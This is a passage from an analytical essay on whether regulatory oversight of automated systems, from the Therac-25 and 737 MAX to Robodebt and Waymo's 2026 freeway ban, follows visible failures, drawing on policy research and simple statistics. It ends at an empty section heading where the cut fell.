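California's most recent intervention, a ban on Waymo's autonomous cars on state freeways, came before anyone was hurt. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a second incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

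The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective work, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has solved the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo has since stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covers only California. Waymo told Paoletto that the incidents near a construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

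By Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on city streets, where they have mostly driven, but much weaker evidence about freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025. The result also depends on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate, since people leave many minor crashes unreported. The analysis doesn't settle whether the cars reduce deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, too few for a reliable comparison.

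This is consistent with what the DMV said, because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that sends several cars at once towards people repairing a road. Injury counts would not reveal that fault until a car hit somebody.

### Whether reporting duties made the response faster

When there was no duty to report, regulators suspended Uber's tests after eight days. They suspended Cruise after 22 days under the federal order, and restricted Waymo six days after the November closure. Three cases of such different severity show no clear improvement in response time. Cruise's reports may have slowed the response, because they left out the worst part of the accident.

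The federal order also does not explain why the Waymo decision came so quickly, since a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything has not had a reportable crash. Officers on Highway 280 saw one incident, and a driver's video of it spread widely online. California had a permit that officials could restrict without waiting for an injury, while Arizona had no such permit in 2018. The federal reports are more useful for finding patterns across many crashes, and they let outsiders check companies' claims about their safety records.

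| Case | First use | First documented warning | Visible failure | Independent oversight in force | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | May 2017 | November 2012, the simulator test; or December 2015, the question about a single sensor | October 2018, Lion Air | March 2019, the grounding; or March 2017, FAA certification | 4 months; or minus 19 months |
| Power grid | 1990s, for the alarm software | 1997, NERC's panel on voluntary rules | August 2003; or November 1965 | June 2007, compulsory standards | Nearly 4 years; or over 41 years |
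| Uber | 2017, for tests in Arizona | 13 March 2018, Miller's email | 18 March 2018 | 26 March 2018, the suspension; or June 2021, the reporting order | 8 days; or 39 months |
| Cruise | June 2022, for paid driverless rides | None known for this fault | October 2023 | August 2023, the DMV has Cruise halve its fleet; or 24 October 2023, the suspension | Minus 2 months; or 22 days |
| Waymo on freeways | November 2025, for public rides | May 2026, the first construction-zone incidents | None | By June 2026, the earlier restrictions; or 11 November 2026, the ban | No value |

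For Cruise, the earlier date is better because the DMV was already supervising the cars closely. In August 2023, the DMV had the company halve its fleet after one of the cars collided with a fire engine. The 737 MAX is harder to date, but the grounding is the fairer choice, and it puts the warning lag at more than six years. The FAA had full legal power over the aircraft and certified it nineteen months before the first crash, so dating oversight from certification would make the case a counterexample, like the Dutch Council of State's rulings. But key FAA officials did not know how MCAS had changed, whereas the Dutch judges had considered the practice they approved.

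## Does oversight usually follow failure, or do we remember only the cases that fit?

Together, the cases so far look like good evidence that oversight follows failure. Where a case had two possible dates, the table uses the better one. For the 1987 crash, it uses the date of the compulsory reviews, 2015, because exchanges could ignore the voluntary ones.

| Case | First use | First documented warning | Visible failure | Independent oversight in force | Warning lag | Response lag |
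|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 1983 | June 1985 | April 1986 | May 1986 | 11 months | 3 weeks |
| 1987 crash | Early 1980s | Not established | October 1987 | February 2015 | No value | 27 years |
| Flash Crash | Early 2000s | January 2010 | May 2010 | July 2011 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Knight Capital | 2003 or earlier | January 2010 | August 2012 | October 2013 | 3 years 9 months | 14 months |
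| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 5 years | 35 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | March 2017 | 2019 | July 2020 | 3 years 4 months | About 1 year |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | Early 2017 | Just under 2 years | About 18 months |
| Detroit face search | 2017 | December 2019 | June 2020 | June 2024 | 4½ years | 4 years |
| South Wales cameras | May 2017 | September 2018 | None | August 2020 | 23 months | No value |
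| LASER | September 2011 | May 2018 | None | August 2018 | 3 months | No value |
| Chicago risk models | 2013 | 2016 | None | January 2020 | Over 3 years | No value |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2003 | January 2024 | December 2019 | 16 years | Minus 4 years |
| 737 MAX | May 2017 | November 2012 | October 2018 | March 2019 | Over 6 years | 4 months |
| Power grid | 1990s | 1997 | August 2003 | June 2007 | 10 years | Nearly 4 years |
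| Uber | 2017 | 13 March 2018 | 18 March 2018 | 26 March 2018 | 13 days | 8 days |
| Cruise | June 2022 | None known | October 2023 | August 2023 | No value | Minus 2 months |
| Waymo on freeways | November 2025 | May 2026 | None | By June 2026 | Weeks | No value |

Eleven of the 17 systems came under oversight after a visible failure, with a median delay of 14 months. The median warning lag was a little over three years. Response lags were shortest for the Therac-25, the 737 MAX and Uber, where somebody already had the legal power to stop the machine. The long lags mostly involved a lawsuit or a new law.

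These counts depend heavily on what we accept as oversight. If existing rules or a regulator's existing powers count, the Therac-25, Knight, Detroit and the 737 MAX become counterexamples, and the number of cases that fit falls from eleven to seven. If the tribunals and courts that heard welfare appeals also count, it falls to four. A defender of the claim could instead date Cruise's oversight from the suspension of its permits, and Horizon's from the inquiry's legal powers in 2021 (with the 2019 judgment as the failure), raising the number to thirteen. I wouldn't put much weight on a result that can range from four to thirteen of the seventeen cases.

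### What a list of known cases leaves out

The choice of cases is a worse problem than the dates. Most of what we know about these systems comes from court judgments, inquiry reports and audits, which exist because someone with authority eventually examined the systems. All 17 came under some outside scrutiny. Because the table includes no failures that went unexamined, we can't use it to estimate how often failure leads to oversight.

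The evidence about warnings has a similar bias. In ten of the eleven cases where oversight came after failure, there was a documented warning beforehand (for the 1987 crash, none has been established). But people search the files for warnings after something has gone wrong, and rarely do so for a system that works.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose we followed 1,000 automated systems for ten years, none of them under oversight at the start.

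| | Oversight began | No oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No visible failure | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

If the failure always came first in the top row, then 20 of the 25 systems under oversight, or 80%, came under it after a failure, and a historian of regulation would conclude that oversight follows failure. But 80 of the 100 failures brought no oversight, so someone who had just lived through one should not expect a regulator to arrive. Both conclusions fit the table because the first is about systems under oversight and the second is about failures.

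Even the 80% figure doesn't show that failure makes oversight more likely. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 systems had failed visibly, and that officials then picked 25 systems to oversee by drawing lots. About 20 of the 25 would have failed beforehand, because 80% of all the systems had. To learn whether failure makes a difference, we have to compare the rows. In the table above, 20% of the systems that failed received oversight, compared with about 0.6% of those that didn't.

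The cases in two of the four inner cells are hard to see. The 80 failures that changed nothing lead to no inquiry and soon drop out of the news. The five systems that came under oversight early may never fail, partly because of the oversight, and then there is no failure to report.

One example of prevention that got little credit is Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency started in 1997 to help American communities prepare buildings and services for disasters. In 2001 an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, and did relatively little damage in Seattle, which had taken part. Birkland reports in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that people attributed this to the project. The Bush administration still ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and the project was too new for its supporters to have firm evidence to the contrary. The supporters may have been wrong about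 Seattle, since one earthquake proves little. But even when a programme works, the only evidence for it is often an absence of damage.

### Why some disasters change policy and others don't

Political scientists have studied this question longer in other fields than in computing. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it in a way researchers could measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021) that a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have much effect, and many have little.

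Uber's fatal collision fits this definition well, but Robodebt fits it badly because its harm built up over thousands of letters and officials knew about the legal problem years before the public did. Most of the research therefore concerns events unlike the slow failures in welfare offices and criminal courts, and we should be careful about applying its results to those failures.

In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland compared how the American news media and Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The size of the disaster explained only part of the difference in their responses, which also depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event.

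A community of engineers and seismologists wanted earthquake research and safer buildings, and kept working for them between disasters. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards in 1977, after large earthquakes in Alaska and California. Hurricanes had forecasters but few comparable advocates for stronger construction, so Congress mostly discussed relief. It did not create a similar programme for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake one. Neither hazard has a mass movement behind it, a situation Birkland describes with the political scientist Peter May's phrase "policy without publics".

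Oil spills have identifiable culprits and organised opponents. The two chambers of Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Nuclear power had organised supporters as well as opponents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents could point to how close the reactor had come to disaster, and supporters could reply that nobody had been killed. The federal nuclear regulator tightened training and emergency planning considerably, but the accident did not settle the political argument.

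Attention can even make agreement harder. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings get much attention in the United States but seldom lead to policy change, because in a bitter dispute each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that a single event rarely makes new policy possible, but experience of several usually does. The rules on exchanges' computers fit that finding, since they became compulsory only after a series of failures.

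A law that follows a disaster may have little to do with what went wrong. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that emergency crews performed reasonably well on 11 September 2001 and that the attacks gave no good reason to reorganise emergency management. Congress put FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security anyway. Birkland thinks the new emphasis on terrorism significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

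### How Congress voted after five disasters

If disasters influence legislators, individual legislators should vote differently afterwards. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested this on the US House of Representatives. He used 380 votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had chosen for its annual scorecard. Fifteen of these votes dealt with problems related to a recent disaster: the toxic waste at Love Canal, the Three Mile Island accident, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl accident or the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn compared how each representative voted on these fifteen with how they voted on other environmental questions in the same year.

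On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster-related votes. Kahn attributes this to differences in the bills. Sponsors of the disaster-related bills had taken the environmental side in about 73% of their own votes, against 57% for sponsors of other bills, and had probably proposed something more ambitious while they had the chance. In the smaller set of votes where he knew the sponsor's record, controlling for it shrank the gap from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

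The average also combines very different results, such as support 15 points higher than usual on Love Canal and 27 points lower on Chernobyl. Kahn had one close comparison, because the House voted on similar proposals to raise the nuclear industry's liability in 1975, before both reactor accidents, and in 1987, after them. Of the members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. Corporate influence seems to have mattered too. A member who took no corporate campaign money was 5.7 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side on the disaster votes, and that figure fell by 7.5 points for each additional tenth of a member's contributions that came from corporations.

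The scorecard mostly excluded votes on which nearly everyone agreed, so it is a poor sample for judging whether disasters produce regulation. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money to train the nuclear regulator's on-site inspectors. That was a direct increase in oversight, but it isn't among Kahn's fifteen votes. His findings therefore apply mainly to contested measures. They also concern how legislators voted, whereas a disaster may have its main effect earlier, by getting a bill to a vote at all. Congress did create a large programme to clean up toxic waste after Love Canal, and a public inventory of chemical releases after Bhopal.

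### A hundred and five deaths and a stalled bill

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) call the old claim that tragedy produces regulation a commonplace among scholars. They describe this "tragedy narrative" as a rival to the theory that industries capture their regulators, and examine one of the narrative's best-known examples, the American drug law of 1938.

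In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It killed 105 people. The law did not require the company to test the product for safety before selling it. When the company learned of the poisonings, it telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back but, according to the FDA, did not mention that it could kill. The agency made the company send a stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. Roosevelt signed the new law eight months after the first deaths.

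But reform had been under way for years. Senate committees held hearings on drug bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* describes a campaign by journalists and consumer organisations for factory inspections, an end to false therapeutic claims, and control of cosmetics and medical devices. By 1937 the effort had stalled. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* recounts how the secretary of agriculture presented the deaths as an avoidable tragedy that required a change in the law, and how the stalled bill was then redrafted. The new version added a requirement, absent from earlier bills, that makers show a new drug to be safe before selling it. The deaths probably changed both the timing of the law and its most important clause, but there was already a bill to revise.

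Doctors had also published concerns about the toxicity of sulfanilamide, and the FDA surveyed its manufacturers in the summer of 1937, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. But the poison was the solvent, so concerns about the drug itself identified neither the harm nor the mechanism and wouldn't count as a warning under the rule used for the Therac-25.

Seven years earlier, in 1930, an adulterated ginger extract that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition paralysed thousands of Americans. An association of victims claimed 30,000 members and asked for federal compensation, without success. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that public policy did not change, and that neighbours and even the victims blamed the drinkers' irresponsibility. It also notes that the FDA had no power to require safety tests, so the same gap in the law was visible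 in 1930, with far more people injured. The later victims, by contrast, had a doctor's prescription, public sympathy and a bill already in Congress. The number of victims clearly did not decide the outcome, but two cases under different presidents can't show which of these other differences mattered most.

The comparative volume *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, looks at oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries, and what followed them varied widely. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept its own. Comparing the two countries helps because the accident was the same for both, so the difference must come from something else, such as their politics or how much each relied on nuclear power.

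### What happens after recorded AI incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how often public authorities respond to AI incidents. The study covers 9,705 entries from three incident databases, using one news article per entry. A language model listed the responses reported in each article and sorted them into 32 types. It found a response in about 6,900 entries. Of those classified, 33.5% to 44.6%, depending on the database, involved courts, police, regulators or governments.

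That range overstates oversight because it includes private lawsuits and investigations that may have produced no result. A narrower label, for action by regulators and governments, applies to 27% of the classified entries from the OECD's monitor and 21% of those from AIAAIC. Both figures drop to 17% if we also count the entries in which the model found no response. Some of those entries did not describe an AI incident, so 17% is probably a little low.

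Two of the study's examples show how much the broad category covers. When lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, a judge fined them and their firm $5,000, but nobody examined the chatbot. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority responded to a breach of ChatGPT users' data by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and giving it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service. Only the Italian order is independent oversight in the sense used here.

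Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit or an order than a quiet repair, which raises the share. But each entry rests on a single article, often the first one about the incident, and an article written in the week of a failure can't include a rule adopted four years later, which lowers the share. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that they recorded announced responses without checking whether anyone carried them out. Because the databases collect incidents, they fill in only the top row of the two-by-two table and don't show how often authorities begin to oversee AI systems that have not visibly gone wrong.

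### A narrower claim, and how to test it

A visible failure seems to make outside oversight more likely, and sometimes much faster, when an agency already has the power to act or organised people already have a proposal. But many visible failures bring no lasting oversight, and some oversight begins without one. Most oversight of automated systems may well follow failure, but 17 chosen cases can't establish that.

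A better study would start from systems instead of failures. Researchers could take every automated system that a set of public agencies bought in a given year, using procurement records, and follow each one for ten years, including those that the agencies quietly dropped. One team would date the warnings and failures, and another would date the start of oversight, so that neither could adjust its dates to fit the expected order. The first team would have to search for warnings just as hard in the files of systems that never failed.

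They could then compare the yearly rate at which oversight begins before and after a visible failure. In the invented example, suppose the 100 failures happened halfway through the ten years on average. That gives about 500 system-years after a failure, in which oversight began 20 times, or 4% a year. In the other 9,500 or so system-years, it began five times, or about 0.05% a year. A gap that large would be hard to dismiss, though the systems that fail may also be the ones with the most users and opponents, and might have come under oversight anyway.

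The chance timing of failures could help with that last difficulty, because some happen in a week when the news is full of something else. In a 2007 study, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send relief after a foreign disaster if it coincided with an event such as the Olympic Games. If software failures that broke during a busy news week led to oversight less often than similar ones in a quiet week, public attention would be the most likely reason.

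## Why do officials wait, and why do early warnings not reach them?

If public attention brings oversight forward, something must have kept officials from acting sooner. They may have had little to gain from acting early, too little evidence, or a sensible wish to learn more before imposing a rule that would be hard to undo. Or perhaps nobody told them about the problem.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

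In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that American legislators act sensibly when they wait for complaints. Other scholars had concluded that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies because it seldom inspected them. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that inspection, which they called police-patrol oversight, is only one way to supervise an agency. In another, which they called fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, and acts when one of them complains.

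*Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) sets out the argument step by step. Patrols take time and money, because somebody has to read documents, commission studies, visit offices and hold hearings. Legislators want to be re-elected, so they look for credit and avoid blame. Much of the time spent on a patrol goes to matters no voter cares about, whereas a complaint comes from somebody who has already done the work of finding the fault and will notice if a legislator helps. Legislators therefore prefer alarms, and since alarms take them almost no effort, they have no reason to neglect oversight. But Congress may patrol more than this suggests. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

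The argument was about Congress and its agencies, but a regulator supervising a company faces much the same choice. How well alarms work depends on who raises them. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) review research on how alarms fail. Someone whom an agency wrongly refuses a benefit will complain, but someone who wrongly receives one will not, so wrongful refusals come to light more often than wrongful awards. People who complain about everything get ignored. In their own analysis of elections, they conclude that a challenger's alarm is useful only if voters can check it with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake.

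That last condition is very hard to meet with software. Sub-postmasters could not check Horizon's error logs, and the hospital physicist in Texas could answer AECL's denials only after he had reproduced the Therac-25's fault himself. Rare disasters are also a problem because passengers have nothing to complain about until an aircraft gets into trouble. Even for frequent, moderate harms such as false welfare debts, where alarms should work best, they took years to work, mainly because of how the agencies handled complaints.

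### Who notices prevention?

Between 1985 and 2004, the American government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters encourage this imbalance. It compared the presidential vote in about 3,100 counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

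Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet spending on preparedness saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections averaged $47 billion, so a 1% increase, which cost $6.7 million, saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, but they wear out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. At 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar. The next dollar would probably save less than this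 average, because agencies tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

The word "myopic" in the title may be unfair to voters. Relief that went directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Since individuals received only 0.4% of the preparedness money, we cannot tell from the data whether voters undervalue prevention or reward whoever gives them money.

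*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that political scientists have misread the public. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to fund prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Real votes are weaker evidence because there are so few of them. Voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of comparable referendums on all subjects, a difference of less than one referendum.

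The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas a real voter seldom hears about a strengthened levee. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. But Morvan and Paty's *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), a study of French municipal elections between 2008 and 2020, found that a disaster reduced a mayor's chance of re-election. Prevention plans limited the damage to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for them.

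Prevention is probably even harder for voters to see in software than in flood control. People can see a levee, but when an inspector gets a supplier to correct a line of code, voters have nothing to look at.

The costs of oversight are much easier to notice than the benefits, because they often fall on a few organisations. Suppose a rule costs 20 firms $1 million each and saves ten million customers $5 each. The rule saves customers $50 million and costs firms $20 million, but each firm would spend up to $1 million to stop it, and hardly any customer would spend an afternoon supporting it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups organise so badly when each member has little at stake. His theory fits share trading better than Robodebt, whose 381,000 victims lost almost A$2,000 each on average. They had enough at stake to organise, but they did not know about one another.

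### What a clean record proves

An official may also wait because nothing has gone wrong so far. How reassuring that should be depends on how often people have used the system. Suppose it fails with probability p on each use, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance at 5%:

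(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

A surgeon with 300 patients and no deaths can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above 1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

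The alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout had run for over three million hours without triggering its bug, according to its maker. If we count each hour as a trial, that record is compatible with up to one failure per million hours. A hundred control rooms running all year would accumulate 876,000 hours, so together they could still average nearly one failure a year. The calculation also works only if future uses resemble past ones. One of the Therac-25's faults depended on fast typing, so treatments by slow typists hardly tested for it.

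The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is usually a poor best guess. A best guess requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what we believed about the failure rate before seeing the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and counts for about as much as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* failures in *n* new trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

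| | Distribution | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trials | Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 |
| After 999 clean trials | Beta(1, 1,998) | About 1 in 2,000 |
| After a failure on the next trial | Beta(2, 1,998) | 1 in 1,000 |

The failure doubles the estimated risk, but this only brings it back to the original 1 in 1,000. The count therefore gives an official who accepted that risk at the start no reason to impose a ban, and an official who now finds it intolerable should have objected before the first trial.

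Officials who were less sure at the start should react more sharply to a failure. A Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior also has a mean of 1 in 1,000, but it counts for only as much as 100 trials. After 999 clean trials the estimate drops to about 1 in 11,000, and a failure on the next trial raises it elevenfold, back to 1 in 1,000. So a large change of mind can be reasonable if the clean record had greatly lowered the officials' estimate.

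A failure can also reveal how a system fails, which counting failures cannot. Once the Texas physicist could produce Malfunction 54 at will, the FDA knew there was a fault to fix and no longer had to guess how likely one was. Similarly, the second 737 MAX crash discredited the assumption about pilots that the FAA had used to estimate the risk.

When policy changes sharply after an event that taught officials almost nothing, the cause is more likely attention than new information. Healy and Malhotra recount that experts called California's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. That August, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument, though engineers could have learned little from it about the condition of California's levees.

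### The same sum for society and for an official

For society, oversight is worth having if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. If C is its yearly cost, p the yearly chance of a serious failure, L the loss from one, and e the share of failures that oversight would prevent, the condition is

C < p × L × e

Suppose oversight costs $2 million a year, and there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost $500 million. If oversight prevents 60% of such failures, it saves an average of $3 million a year, so it is worth having.

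Now consider an official who pays the $2 million from her agency's budget. People blame her only for harm that becomes public, and only if it does so while she is in the job. If v is the share of harm that meets this description, her condition is

C < p × L × e × v

When v is 20%, she sees a benefit of $0.6 million against a cost of $2 million, so she waits. A visible failure may change her estimate of the risk, her chance of being blamed for the next failure, or both.

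| | p | v | Benefit to society | Benefit the official counts | Does she act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | 1% | 20% | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Only the evidence changes | 2% | 20% | $6 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Only attention changes | 1% | 90% | $3 million | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Both change | 2% | 90% | $6 million | $5.4 million | Yes |

With these numbers, she would act on attention alone but not on evidence alone. The result depends on the numbers chosen. If v had been 40% from the start, doubling the risk would have been enough by itself to make her act.

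The same official may then do too much. Suppose the failure has changed both the evidence and the level of attention, and she is considering a rule that also costs firms $50 million a year in ways that voters never notice. She still weighs $5.4 million against $2 million and imposes the rule, although it costs society nearly nine times what it saves. Healy and Malhotra suggest that American airport security after September 2001 may be a real example. Outside scrutiny can also make the people under it too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, a study of how to monitor officials, uses the example of the Los Angeles police to describe staff who worry excessively about being investigated.

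### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reassess his work in light of current concerns about responsibility in innovation.

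If a rule is costly to reverse, waiting can be the better choice. Suppose firms would have to spend $100 million rebuilding their systems to comply, and could not get the money back. There is a 30% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it will do $40 million of harm a year for ten years. Otherwise it is harmless. A rule imposed now would prevent an expected $120 million of harm, for an expected net gain of $20 million. If officials wait a year and learn whether the technology is dangerous, they need to impose the rule only if it is, and the rule would then prevent the remaining $360 million of harm. The expected net gain from waiting is therefore 0.3 × ($360 million − $100 million), or $78 million.

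But some harms cannot be reversed either. If the first year of a dangerous technology did $300 million of harm instead of $40 million, acting now would be worth 0.3 × $660 million − $100 million, or $98 million, while waiting would still be worth only $78 million. Dollar figures also measure some harms badly. Later rules could not bring back the passengers killed in the second 737 MAX crash, or give Seema Misra back her time in prison.

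Waiting is also useless unless somebody learns something from it. The example assumed that the truth would be known after a year, but agencies that examined nothing could have waited ten years without learning it. Inspection is one way to find out, and a government can stop it a year later at little cost. The case for waiting is therefore strong for expensive, permanent rules but weak for inspection. Collingridge himself favoured decisions that are cheap to correct.

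His dilemma only partly fits Robodebt and the 737 MAX. In both cases, somebody had identified the central problem before the system went into use, when it would have been cheap to fix, but that knowledge did not reach the outsiders who could have acted on it.

### How organisations lose a warning

In 1966 a heap of mining waste slid down a hillside onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The people responsible for mines believed the danger was underground and the heaps were harmless. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

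The sociologist Barry Turner used the inquiry into Aberfan and two others to study how organisations miss such warnings. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) found that the disasters shared several features, including rigid beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from a larger one. Turner used the term "incubation period" for the years in which unnoticed or misunderstood events pile up. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that by the end of this period "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant".

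AECL's engineers believed that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they discounted what hospitals told them. After the Hamilton accident they suspected a turntable switch, and repairing it gave them a reason to stop looking for the real cause. The Post Office's belief that sub-postmasters were dishonest had a similar effect.

People can also notice a warning, study it and come to accept it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Starting with the second shuttle flight, in 1981, some rings came back eroded. Engineers measured the damage, calculated that the joints would still hold, and classed it as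 an acceptable risk. When later flights brought worse damage, they accepted that too, partly because every shuttle had returned safely.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, and each decision made the next one look normal. She did not blame reckless managers for breaking the rules.

The shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. It had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and by the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 8. Conditions also differed between flights. Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning, and the O-rings in its boosters sealed more slowly in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but their managers overruled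 them.

Something similar seems to have happened with the Therac-25, whose operators saw so many harmless error messages that one said she had become insensitive to them. The 97 emails at Knight Capital are a weaker example, because nobody there had studied the warning and decided to tolerate it.

It is easy to be too hard on people who miss a warning. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) notes that warning signs become painfully clear in hindsight, and many of the alarms an organisation receives may be false. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example in which even a very good test raised an alarm that was probably false. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, starting from a Beta(1, 999) prior. But only about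 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for, so the chance that she had it was 5.3%.

The alarm was probably false, but a 5% chance of a serious illness is ample reason for another test. The example also shows why an upper limit is a bad estimate. If the three statisticians had used the rule of three's upper limit as the false positive rate, to be cautious, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at only 1.8%.

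### Complaints handled one at a time

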